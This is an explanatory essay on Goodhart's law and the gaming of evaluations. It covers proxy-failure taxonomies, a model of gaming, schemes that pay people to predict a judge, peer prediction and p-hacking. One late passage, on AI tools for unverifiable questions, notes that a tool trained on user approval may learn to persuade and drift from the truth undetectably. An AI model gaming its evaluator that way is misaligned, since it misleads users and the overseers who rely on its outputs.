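# Goodhart's law and the gaming of evaluations that stand in for truth

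## What happens to a measure of truth when people are rewarded for its result

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The law began in monetary policy, but economists, computer scientists and philosophers now apply it to almost any score with consequences attached. These include the scores and rulings people rely on when they cannot check for themselves whether something is true or good. For example, editors rely on referees, gamblers on an official result, and patients on a licensing exam that their doctor passed.

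A shopper who wants a kettle that will last can't tell beforehand which ones will, so they rely on the average star rating from earlier buyers. As long as those buyers write what they think and nobody's income depends on the rating, a kettle with 4.6 stars is usually better than one with 3.9. Then the shop starts to rank kettles by their stars, and sales follow the ranking. The seller can now raise the average by fitting a better heating element, but also by asking for reviews on the day of delivery, before faults have had time to appear, or by quietly refunding anyone who posts five stars. The last two methods raise the rating without improving the kettle.

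The star average is a proxy, something observable that people use in place of what they want to know because the two usually go together. It is also a verdict, the result of an evaluation process (an acceptance, a score, a ruling, a settled bet) that people use as a proxy for truth or quality. The judge is whoever or whatever produces the verdict. The kettle's judge is a crowd of buyers, but a judge can also be a single person, a panel, a vote, a program or a language model. Ground truth is the fact itself, or a check so direct that nobody disputes it, which for a kettle might mean boiling it every morning for five years.

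Fitting the better element is honest improvement, because it raises the verdict by raising the quality that the verdict should measure. Asking for early reviews is gaming, because it raises the verdict on the seller's product without improving its quality. The refund is a form of gaming that we can call manipulating the judge, which means influencing the judge or the judge's sources by persuasion, pressure, payment or tampering.

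Whether someone has improved or merely gamed a test can depend on whose purposes the test serves. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual contrast between a student who learns the material and one who perfects test-taking strategies. Most earlier work considers only an evaluator and a person being evaluated. The paper adds society, on whose behalf the evaluator is at least nominally acting. It sorts every state a person might be in by whether the person can reach it with the effort available, whether it passes the test, whether the evaluator wants it, and whether society wants it. In one example, a competent law graduate takes golf lessons to get through interviews at an elite firm. If the firm values golf as a sign of class background, she has gamed its test, because lessons do not change where she comes from. But she deserved to pass by the standard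 society cares about, which is competence in law.

The people whose job is to prevent gaming do not always resist it, because they may benefit from it too. When a university inflates its grades, its students gain, and the university may receive better teaching evaluations from them and larger donations from alumni. Outsiders, however, learn less from the grades.

Goodhart's law applies even if truth is defined as what the right process would conclude, because people are rewarded for the verdicts of a different process. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, held roughly this view of truth in 1878, when he tied it to the opinion on which all who investigate would finally agree. His inquiry is an ideal one that runs for as long as it needs to. Nobody can lobby it or look up its conclusion, so nobody can base rewards on it. Salaries, prizes and prestige depend on an actual process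 with a deadline, a budget and particular judges, and its result is at best evidence of what the ideal one would conclude. The same is true of proposals to pay people for predicting what a careful judge would decide, because a real judge has to decide at least occasionally.

Some verdicts define something by rule. A jury's verdict determines whether a defendant is legally guilty, but it is only evidence of whether he committed the act. Bribing a juror can change his legal guilt but not what he did. People who treat the verdict as final on both questions overlook the difference that gaming exploits.

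### From monetary policy to a saying

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed the law in 1975 in a paper on British monetary management. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart was thinking of the relationship between the quantity of money and both prices and economic activity. It had looked reasonably stable, so policymakers tried to control prices and activity by controlling the quantity of money, and the relationship broke down.

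Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a related claim about social indicators in the same decade, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably came first. He held that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's version includes people's motives, while Goodhart's mentions only a regularity and someone putting pressure on it.

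In 1997, Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist writing about audit in universities, gave the law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Davies, in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, complains that replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure" lost most of the law's content. A thermostat targets the temperature it measures, and its reading remains just as good. Health authorities that want to eliminate smallpox can count infections and aim to reduce the count. Central banks have mostly abandoned intermediate targets and now aim at inflation itself. Davies argues that the problem Goodhart described arose because policymakers targeted something they believed was related to what they wanted, and that the remedy is to target what they want directly. Davies would rather call teaching to the test a failure to test for the right outcomes.

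That is good advice when people can follow it, but truth is among the hardest things to target directly. A journal editor needs referees because the editor can't observe whether a paper is true, and so can only target what the referees report. The thermostat example is also easier than it seems because it leaves out people with a stake in the reading. A tenant who wants more heat than the landlord allows can hang a bag of ice on the sensor. Davies acknowledges in the essay that gaming the system is a more general and more complicated problem than the one Goodhart described, and that targeting the right thing does not guarantee success.

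### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together, that make a proxy diverge from a goal. In their set-up, a regulator wants some goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold.

If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, whatever scores above a high threshold will tend to be both good and lucky. For example, suppose referees score papers whose quality has a variance of 1, the noise in the scores has a variance of 0.25, and both follow a bell curve. A paper that scores 3 points above average then has an expected quality only 2.4 points above average. This effect occurs with any inexact measure, even when nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant call it regressional.

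The extremal mechanism occurs when selecting for extreme values of a measure leads outside the range in which its relation to the truth was first observed. A wind gauge, for example, may be accurate up to the speed it was designed for and read too low above that, so anyone who selects for extreme readings ends up where the relation between readings and wind has changed. This can also happen without a fault in the instrument, when a simple rule that fitted ordinary cases, such as a straight line through a short stretch of a curve, fails far outside them.

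In the causal mechanism, the regulator raises the proxy by means that do not advance the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register, for example, raises them without improving learning. Building windmills where a model predicts strong wind is a less obvious case, because enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model's predictions wrong. Here the regulator can understand the original relation perfectly and still destroy it by acting.

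The adversarial mechanism involves other agents with their own goals. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. The scheme supposedly ended with more cobras than before. Even without a bounty, someone who knows which metric a regulator will use for selection can arrange for whatever he favours to be among the high scorers, so that the regulator's selection favours it. Adversaries may also use the other mechanisms. For example, a seller can deliberately exploit noise in reviews by listing one kettle under ten names and withdrawing the nine with the worst early reviews.

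*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum essay, disputes parts of Garrabrant's earlier version of this scheme. It mainly objects that the regressional mechanism is not what Goodhart meant. Garrabrant illustrated that mechanism with basketball. Height correlates with ability, but searching for the tallest person will not find the best player. The essay replies that height was a decent but imperfect guide before anyone selected on it and remains one among tall people, so nothing has collapsed. It prefers to reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation, rather than widen the definition to cover every disappointment with an imperfect proxy.

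The essay also criticizes the "adversarial" category as too broad, though its author partly withdraws the objection, saying that the category is a good one but needs dividing. The category combines badly shaped incentives with corrupted information. A tax rate that jumps at a certain income is a badly shaped incentive, because it gives people just below that income a reason to earn no more. Information was corrupted when executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, inflated earnings statements because their bonuses depended on reported earnings. Manheim replied that the joint paper had already conceded that the adversarial case was less clear than the others. He also pointed to his later work, which argues that every failure among several agents is ultimately one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

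The essay seems right about Goodhart's wording on the regressional point, and there is also a practical reason to agree with it. Error that existed before anyone offered a reward calls for a better instrument or a second independent opinion, whereas error that the reward causes may get worse even if the instrument stays the same. The term "adversarial" is inconveniently broad because it covers nearly everything people do to win a favourable verdict, from choosing a good moment to bribing the judge, and these call for very different defences.

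### A small model of gaming

A short model can include both ordinary error and error caused by rewards. It follows the approach of *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which studies people who differ in what they would do if nothing depended on the result and in how easily they can raise the result.

Let the verdict on a piece of work be V = T + e + m, where T is the work's truth or quality, e is noise, and m is the number of points added by gaming. Gaming puts a burden of m²/(2k) on the author, and each extra point adds more to it than the last. The number k is the author's ease of gaming; someone with k = 2 bears half the burden of someone with k = 1 for the same inflation. Skill, money, connections or a lack of scruple can raise k. Each point of the verdict earns a reward of b.

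An author who games by m gains bm and loses m²/(2k). The marginal gain is b and the marginal loss is m/k, so the author increases m until the two are equal, at m = bk. Verdicts are then V = T + e + bk.

How much does such a verdict reveal about quality? A convenient measure is the squared correlation between the two, which is the share of the variation in quality that a reader can predict from verdicts with a straight-line rule. If quality, noise and ease of gaming are independent of one another, the covariance of V with T is simply Var(T), the variance of V is the sum of its three parts, and the squared correlation comes to

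Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e) + b²Var(k)).

Take variances of 1 for quality, 0.25 for noise and 1 for ease of gaming, and let k average 3.

| Reward per point (b) | Average inflation of the verdict | Squared correlation with quality | Squared correlation with ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The shortfall from 1 to 0.80 in the top row is ordinary measurement error, which the forum essayist would not count as Goodhart's. The reward causes the further drop in the rows below. The variance it adds grows with the square of b, so a small reward does little harm, but doubling the reward quadruples the added variance. In practice b rarely starts at zero, because careers and sales depend on verdicts before anyone adds a prize.

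The last column shows what Frankel and Kartik call muddled information. As the stakes rise, the verdict becomes a worse guide to quality and a better guide to skill at gaming. At b = 1 it measures both equally well, and at b = 2 it mostly measures skill at gaming. Frankel and Kartik also point out that a new audience can make a measure less informative for the existing one. If one employer rewards a test score at 1 per point and a second begins to do the same, candidates face a reward of 2 per point. The first employer has changed nothing, but the squared correlation between score and quality drops from 0.44 to 0.19.

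The formula contains the variance of k, not its average. If everyone games with equal ease, Var(k) is zero and the squared correlation stays at 0.80 however large the reward, because all verdicts rise by the same amount and keep their order. Rising scores therefore don't prove that a measure has become worse at ranking candidates. Comparisons among this year's candidates remain as reliable as before, but gaming will distort comparisons with last year's candidates or with a fixed pass mark.

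Even when everyone games equally, each author puts b²k/2 into it, which at b = 2 and k = 3 is 6 points' worth of effort that improves no one's work or rank. No author can stop alone without falling 6 points behind. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describe a similar trap in statistical prediction, in which people keep manipulating their data even though it is futile. They partly blame the statisticians, who aim for accurate predictions and ignore the burden on the people they score.

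The effect of gaming also depends on whether those who do better work find gaming easier. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and ease of gaming. With the same variances as before, the squared correlation between verdict and quality becomes (1 + bρ)² / (1.25 + b² + 2bρ). At b = 1, this is 0.69 when ρ = 0.5, compared with 0.44 in the independent case. Once ρ passes about 0.72, it exceeds 0.80, its value without gaming, so the verdict reveals more with gaming than without. This happens because gaming widens the gap between the verdicts on good and bad work, while the noise stays the same size. Without noise, gaming cannot make the verdict more informative. In the noiseless model of *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), behaviour without incentives already reveals the trait completely, so gaming can only reduce what it reveals.

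Signalling theory contains a stronger version of the favourable case. If people differ only in quality, and those of higher quality always need less effort to gain an extra point, there is an equilibrium in which people at each level of quality get a different score. A reader who knows the equilibrium can work out quality exactly from the score. The reader can no longer do this if people also differ in how easily they can game the measure, for reasons unrelated to quality.

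The sign of the correlation varies from case to case. Frankel and Kartik expect it to be positive for school tests, because well-off families buy both good preparation and help with studying to the test. They think a negative correlation is plausible for sellers on a shopping platform, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. A negative correlation is much worse. At ρ = −0.5 and b = 1, the squared correlation is 0.20. At b = 2 it is exactly zero, so a shopper can learn nothing about the kettle from its stars. If the reward is larger still, more stars indicate a worse kettle.

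The model assumes that authors can only inflate, not honestly improve, so every reward looks harmful. A real reward may also get the seller to fit the better heating element. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides on the same research, note that a designer should put more weight on the data if the effort that changes them is productive. How easily someone can game a measure is also sometimes useful information. The ability to prepare for an exam may predict how a student copes with later courses, so a college might reasonably want to know about it. The model also assumes that each author's gaming affects only that author's verdict. Someone who manipulates a judge on whom many people rely can shift many verdicts at once, and averaging over more cases will not remove that shift.

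### How far to rely on a verdict that people are gaming

The reader of a verdict has some control over b, because the reward is often the reader's reliance on the verdict. A search engine that ranks pages by certain features, for example, rewards websites for displaying them. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik work out how strongly such a reader should respond. The reader assigns each person something desirable, such as a rank or a loan, in proportion to the observed score, and wants the assignment to match the person's true quality as closely as possible. The constant of proportionality, β, is both the weight on the data and the strength of the incentive to game it.

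They illustrate this with a case in which quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and there is no noise. Before anyone games, scores match quality one for one, so a naive reader sets β at 1. People then respond by gaming, which makes the scores much less informative about quality. Even after subtracting the average inflation, the reader's average squared error is 1, the same as from ignoring the scores and treating everyone as average.

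A reader who notices the change will collect new data and lower the weight. People will then game less, and the reader will adjust again. The process can settle at a weight of about 0.68, where the rule fits the data it generates. By the same formula, the squared error there is about 0.32. Ordinary re-estimation removes most of the damage from naive reliance.

Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the reader can do better still by giving the scores less weight than the data seem to justify. In the example, the best weight is about 0.59, with a squared error of about 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from the resting point barely worsens the fit, because the error curve is flat there, and the resulting drop in gaming makes the scores more informative, which more than compensates. The improvement is modest in this example but can be very large when better people find gaming harder and the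 other quantities take suitable values. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, however, and do not offer it as a guide to any particular application. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the approach to scores that combine several features, each open to gaming to a different degree, and finds that under certain conditions the best rule again underweights every feature.

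Such restraint is hard to keep up. When the weight is 0.59, people game the scores less, so the scores become more trustworthy, and anyone who repeated the analysis would then arrive at a weight of about 0.74. Adopting that weight would start the gaming again. A single platform that sets its own ranking rule may be able to keep the lower weight, but a bank with many competitors probably cannot, because a lender that relies less on credit scores than its rivals do is at a disadvantage. The same goes for colleges that compete for students with high test scores.

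## Paying people to predict what a careful judge will decide

People have less reason to game a verdict when readers give it less weight. Several proposals instead make the verdict a target on purpose, by paying people to predict what a careful judge would decide. This lets a slow judgment of a few cases guide decisions about many others. Predictors earn money by matching the judge's conclusion, whether or not it is true, so the judge has to be both competent and hard to influence.

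### Future historians and Samantha

The economist Robin Hanson has long advocated prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose payout depends on how a question turns out. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, he proposes markets where people bet on how historians a century or two from now will rate today's scholars or their papers. The historians would judge how influential a work should have been if people had chosen more fairly whom to listen to. Hanson chose this criterion to correct for scholars who rise through organisational politics. In an earlier post, *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018), he says the historians should consider, among other things, how important the topic was and how true and novel the claims were.

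Suppose a market opens on a new paper. Traders buy contracts if they think the paper will rank higher than the price implies, and sell if they think it will rank lower. After a century, a lottery picks perhaps one paper in a hundred, and historians rank the chosen papers against others of their time. The higher a paper's rank, the more its contracts pay. Trades in the other 99% are void and the traders get their stakes back, so the price estimates how a paper would rank if historians examined it. Traders don't have to wait a century to make money, because they can sell their contracts, as owners of thirty-year bonds do. Meanwhile, universities and journals can consult the price when they hire or publish.

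In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, Hanson imagines charging authors who think the world has neglected them to have future historians evaluate their work. A $10 fee that earns 3% a year above inflation grows to about $190 in a century. If a lottery selects one work in a hundred for evaluation, historians can spend about $19,000 on each selected work, or about $339,000 at 6%. To stop grateful historians from giving every customer top marks, Hanson would have them redistribute a fixed total of attention, so that they could raise one work only by lowering others.

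In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who was building a forecasting platform, described a scheme with a much shorter wait. In his example, Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10 after a thorough review. Many people trust her scores, but she can't review everything. A group of predictors gets a month to forecast her scores for 100 papers, giving a probability for each possible score. She then picks ten of the papers at random and reviews them. The predictors' pay can depend on how accurate they were on those ten, although Gooen left the formula open. Readers use the forecasts for the other 90, and after several rounds they know how far to trust the predictors.

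Samantha could use her 400 hours to give all 100 papers 4 hours each, or to give ten papers 40 hours each. The lottery lets her choose the second option and still have ratings for the other 90. It also keeps the forecasts honest if the predictors are paid by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that such a rule still works if the sponsor applies it only with some probability. The lottery multiplies the expected payment for every possible forecast by the same number, so the best forecast stays the same.

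However, the scheme rewards honest forecasts of Samantha's score rather than of a paper's quality. Someone who thinks a paper deserves an 8 but expects her to give it a 5 should forecast 5. If she undervalues a whole field, the scheme will extend her mistake from ten papers to a hundred, and a predictor who notices the bias can earn money by matching it but not by telling her about it.

### A trial with one evaluator

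Lagerros, Goldhaber and colleagues (2019) tried such a scheme in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Their judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She selected eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours researching them.

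The 19 forecasters whom the organisers found through their own networks did well. Their average forecast scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, which is roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's first estimates scored about −4, which is like giving it 5%. But the forecasts cost about 20% more per question than her research, and the companion post on the project's impact and challenges estimates that a dollar spent on forecasters bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her research. Most of the gain came from the first two forecasts on each question, so a smaller group might have been good value.

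The organisers call this an exploration rather than an experiment, and the forecasts in two smaller earlier trials were poor. Van Nostrand checked eight claims out of ten, so the trial is also weak evidence of how hard people will work when the chance of a check is one in a hundred.

A larger experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, supports the idea that predicting a good judge can motivate people almost as well as predicting events. It divided 1,284 online participants among three kinds of payment: a flat fee, a reward for accuracy about the outcome, and a reward for matching the forecasts of a separate group with an excellent record. Participants rewarded for matching the expert group were significantly more accurate than those on a flat fee, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those rewarded for accuracy about the outcome. However, the participants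 had no obvious way of influencing the experts.

Van Nostrand's forecasters did have a way to influence her, because she read their comments before reaching her conclusions. The organisers first removed predictions and opinions from the comments, leaving the sources and models. When she later saw the full versions, she changed none of her answers. The payment formula rewarded forecasters for beating the group's average, so anyone who shared useful information was helping competitors. Several wrote detailed comments anyway, and the organisers suggest they may have done so because they knew she would read them. There is no sign that anybody tried to mislead her. But people with a stake in her answer still chose the sources in the comments, and the organisers warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They proposed repeating the test on claims with known answers while hiding the comments from her.

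### What it is worth to move the judge

A predictor can gain by forecasting the judge's decision correctly or by moving the decision closer to the forecast. Gooen expected some predictors to learn which arguments and data matter to Samantha, the judge, and to write summaries to convince her. He acknowledged that a good summary might save her time and improve her scores, but a selective one could bias her.

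Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts on one paper. Each contract pays the paper's score in dollars, from 0 to 1, and the market refunds the purchase price if Samantha does not evaluate the paper. Once she has drawn the paper, raising its score from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth $1,000 to the trader. Before the draw, when the paper has a one in ten chance of selection, the same influence is worth $100 on average. If the influence costs $300, the trader loses $200 on average by buying it before the draw and gains $700 by buying it once the paper is drawn.

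A trader with the same holding in all 100 papers would have to spend $30,000 on influence before the draw to gain $10,000. After the draw, the trader could gain the same $10,000 by spending $3,000 on the ten selected papers. The organisers should therefore keep the selection secret until the scores are final, and ideally even Samantha should not know which of the papers on her desk count.

The lottery offers less protection than these figures suggest, because it also cuts the expected reward for honest research to a tenth. Lagerros and colleagues note that rewards would have to grow in proportion if forecasters covered more claims than the evaluator could check. If the sponsor multiplies all payouts by ten, moving the score by 0.1 is again worth $1,000 before the draw, and $10,000 after it. The lottery saves the judge's time, but it discourages influence before the draw only as much as it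 discourages research.

The trader can also try to influence Samantha's general taste rather than her opinion of single papers. For example, an essay that persuades her to judge small studies less harshly could raise many of the scores she is about to give. The lottery does little to prevent this, because she is certain to draw some papers and the trader doesn't need to know which.

Every contract that gains from a higher score has someone on the other side who loses, and who therefore has a reason to answer the essay. But the losers may be many people with small holdings, or a market maker that trades the sponsor's money without any opinion on the score. Hanson expects a related problem in *More Academic Prestige Futures*, that academics will buy contracts on their own work to raise the price. He argues that other traders will anticipate this and push the price back down, making money from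 the academics. That is a reasonable answer to attempts to distort the price, but not to attempts to influence the historians whose ratings will settle the contracts. If traders expect someone to influence the historians successfully, they will raise the price themselves. Traders in some real markets have already attacked the sources that settle their bets.

### Secrecy, delay and several panels

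Hiding the judge's identity stops predictors from tailoring what they write to her, but it may also stop them from predicting her decisions. The 2019 trial had a second group of forecasters, online crowdworkers who did not know that Van Nostrand had chosen the claims and would judge them. They scored about −4, and relying on their average estimates would have been worse than relying on her three-minute guesses. They also had less experience and put in less effort, so secrecy was not their only disadvantage. It would also be hard to keep a judge both trusted and anonymous, because her authority usually depends on people knowing her earlier work.

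Hanson's long delay rules out bribery, because most of the historians haven't been born yet, but it probably leaves traders some incentive to influence the verdict in other ways. That incentive would be tiny if the contracts paid in dollars. At a 3% return, $1,000 a century from now is worth about $52 today, and a 1% chance of receiving it is worth about 50 cents. But few traders would lock up dollars for a century on those terms, so the contracts would probably have to pay in an asset that grows, such as shares, and the gain from influence would grow with it. A trader who has done something to improve a paper's reputation with posterity can also sell as soon as the price responds.

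The historians will rely on records such as survey articles, memoirs, archives and obituaries, and anyone with a stake in the ratings can start shaping those records now. Later judges can also have biases that nobody planned. One reader of Hanson's proposal suspected that a loyalist who argued against American independence in the late 1700s would get a less fair hearing today than at the time, because later generations admire the winners of historical battles. Someone replied that some biases do last very long, but that most people expect others to fade, so posterity still offers neglected authors a better chance.

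Hanson would also use several groups of historians who are unaware of one another and take their median rating. Suppose the groups would otherwise agree and each costs $300 to influence. To move the median of three groups, a trader must influence two of them, for $600. With five groups it takes three, for $900, and with seven it takes four, for $1,200, more than the $1,000 at stake. Adding groups therefore works when a trader has to influence each one separately, but not if all seven read the same archive, because one misleading source could then sway every group.

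Hanson suggests about a one in three chance that other historians will repeat an evaluation thirty years later, with much of the original historians' money and status depending on the result. That would encourage careful work, but it would also make each generation of historians try to predict the next generation's judgments, with the same temptation to leave behind a record that makes their ratings look right.

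As a first step, Hanson wants to pay several teams of historians to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago. The sponsors could then see how well the teams agree, and how agreement varies with the field, the effort and the time elapsed. If independent teams disagreed widely, traders would have nothing stable to bet on, and learning that would be worth the trial's modest price. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because historians with similar training and the same documents can share an error, and nobody can check how influential a forgotten paper should have been. The scientists whose work is ranked are also mostly dead, and no money depends on the ranks, so the trial would measure how reliable the historians are before anyone has a reason to influence them.

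### Paying people without a judge

The simplest scheme without a judge pays people for agreeing with one another. Lehmann describes a game from 2004 that rewarded two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Such a scheme rewards people for saying what most others are likely to say and discourages them from contributing special knowledge.

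Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, instead pays people according to how well their reports predict the reports of others. Suppose that half of the papers a journal receives are good, and that a referee likes a good paper 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If one referee likes a paper, the chance that a second will like it is 68%. If the first dislikes it, the chance is 32%. The editor treats each referee's report as the corresponding forecast and pays the referee one dollar minus the square of the forecast's error. If the second referee is honest, the first earns 78 cents on average for an honest report and 65 cents for a false one.

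Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. But if both referees say "I like it" about every paper, each earns 90 cents. Lehmann reports an experiment in which online workers played a similar game repeatedly and soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. Workers on a fixed wage, who earned nothing extra for the truth, were more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed wage, though, because coordination was easy and honesty took no effort. The scheme also relies on the editor knowing the percentages and on the referees having the same starting beliefs.

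The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the organiser to know those starting beliefs, though the respondents must still share them. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than others do, so they expect the group to underestimate how common their own true answer is. The method needs a large group, and it too has equilibria in which respondents answer dishonestly and earn at least as much as they would by being honest.

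Most tests of the serum have assured participants, without explaining the formula, that truthful answers pay best. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the assurance, hypothetical answers fell to 47%. Lehmann argues that such results support the assurance, which would work equally well without a formula behind it. The assurance may also be false, since honesty pays best only if the other respondents are honest and the formula's assumptions hold.

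Some newer designs make collusion less attractive. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. A participant's reward increases with how much its answer helps an expert predict the other participants' answers. If everyone gives the same answer regardless of what they know, that answer doesn't help the expert and earns no reward. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff.

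Such proofs usually assume that people value their rewards in proportion to their scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that honesty may stop being an equilibrium when they don't, for example when a grader receives a bonus only for passing a threshold. It develops mechanisms that work for anyone who prefers a higher score. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) observes that, despite two decades of work, few mechanisms have good incentives without assumptions about how participants' information is related.

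*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses the last forecast, rather than a judge's decision, as a stand-in for the truth. People report probabilities one after another, and each sees the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It pays earlier forecasters according to how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them. The last few receive a flat fee, because they are too close to the end to be scored safely. If the organisers want about 20 scored forecasters and 5 on a flat fee, they set the chance of closing at one in 25.

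An early forecaster might exaggerate to mislead the next one, but enough new information should arrive before the market closes to make this unprofitable. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs and have private information that is independent once the truth is fixed. That last assumption fails if many of them read the same newspaper. Someone who plants a false story there can shift the final forecast, and the market has no outside fact to correct the error.

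Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step. Lehmann found two experiments with simpler self-resolving markets, which pay out at the closing price. In one, these markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but so few participants passed the comprehension check that participants may not have noticed how the two kinds of market differed. The other had only 78 participants, and its self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

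Occasional checks may be the better choice where someone can check at least some of the answers. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider students who grade one another's work, a little of which teaching assistants can regrade. Under the simple scheme, there is some probability that a student's reward depends on agreeing with the teaching assistant. Otherwise, the student receives the reward regardless. They show that this scheme gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms. The scheme is close to Gooen's design, with a teaching assistant in Samantha's role.

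### AI tools for questions that nobody can check

Gooen hoped that software could eventually learn from human forecasters to predict the judge. *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of rapid AI progress, considers a broader class of AI tools that help people find out what is true. Forethought expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building these tools. As development becomes cheaper, other factors will limit progress, including computing power, users' trust and access to ground truth. Coding agents have become so good partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. Developers can also test forecasting tools against events, at least for questions that resolve soon.

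Conceptual research offers no such test. People are bad at telling whether an explanation clarifies a problem or merely satisfies them, so a tool trained on users' approval may learn to persuade. Developers can pay experts for their judgment, but this gets relatively more expensive as machines take over the other work. Forethought expects the general good sense of existing models to make most tools useful, and the shortage of ground truth to matter mainly when developers try to make them excellent. This is a forecast rather than a finding, but it fits the difference between code and philosophy.

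Forethought worries more that a training method could make a tool very powerful but point it slightly away from the truth, without anyone being able to detect the error. It calls this essentially Goodhart's law. If developers use another AI system as the judge, they need some reason to think that its errors will shrink rather than grow over successive rounds of training. Forethought has no clear picture of a solution. Random checks would make a human judge affordable, but paying for 40 hours of Samantha's time is worthwhile only if she can tell a good argument from a pleasing one by the end.

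## Statistical significance as a condition of publication

Scientific journals can't ask someone like Samantha to spend 40 hours on every submission. In much of psychology, medicine and economics, they rely partly on a calculation instead. Suppose a researcher gives a memory pill to 20 people and a dummy pill to 20 others, and the first group remembers more words. The difference could be due to luck, since no two groups are exactly alike. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the pill did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

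The 0.05 threshold limits false positives. If researchers test many useless pills, once each and by a method they fixed beforehand, about 5% of the tests will come out significant. But a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the pill is useless. That chance also depends on how likely the pill was to work before the test, and on how many other analyses the researchers tried.

The British statistician Ronald Fisher recommended the one-in-twenty level in the 1920s as a convenient guide. Journals gradually made it a condition of publication, partly because a null result, one that misses the threshold, is hard to interpret. The treatment may not work, or the study may have been too small to show that it does. Researchers need publications to get jobs, so they have a strong reason to want significant results. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues,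 2023) describes a study in which Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments whose proposals had won a competition. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published.

Publication bias is the preference of editors and referees for significant results. Authors game this preference by p-hacking, for example by trying different analyses or collecting more data until the p-value falls below the threshold.

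### How many significant results are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. They get 80 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so 64% of their significant results are true.

If each researcher instead measures five independent outcomes and reports whichever one is significant, a false hypothesis has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false positive. The 900 false hypotheses then yield about 207 significant results, and if power stays at 80%, only 28% of all significant results are true. Testing five outcomes would also give researchers more chances to detect real effects, but even if they detected all 100 true hypotheses, the share would rise only to 33%.

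These figures depend heavily on the share of hypotheses that are true, as *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect* emphasises. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 94% of significant results would be true at the nominal threshold and 78% with five outcomes. A field that tests surprising ideas will therefore publish more false results than one that tests obvious ones, even if researchers in both are equally careful.

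### Reaching the threshold without an effect

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments in which no effect existed, starting with two groups of 20 people. It counted how often a researcher with some freedom in the analysis could find at least one significant result. The last column below applies these rates to the example in which one hypothesis in ten is true and power is 80%.

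| What the researcher may do | False positive rate | Share of significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Run one test, fixed in advance | 5% | 64% |
| Choose between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% | 48% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 54% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% | 43% |
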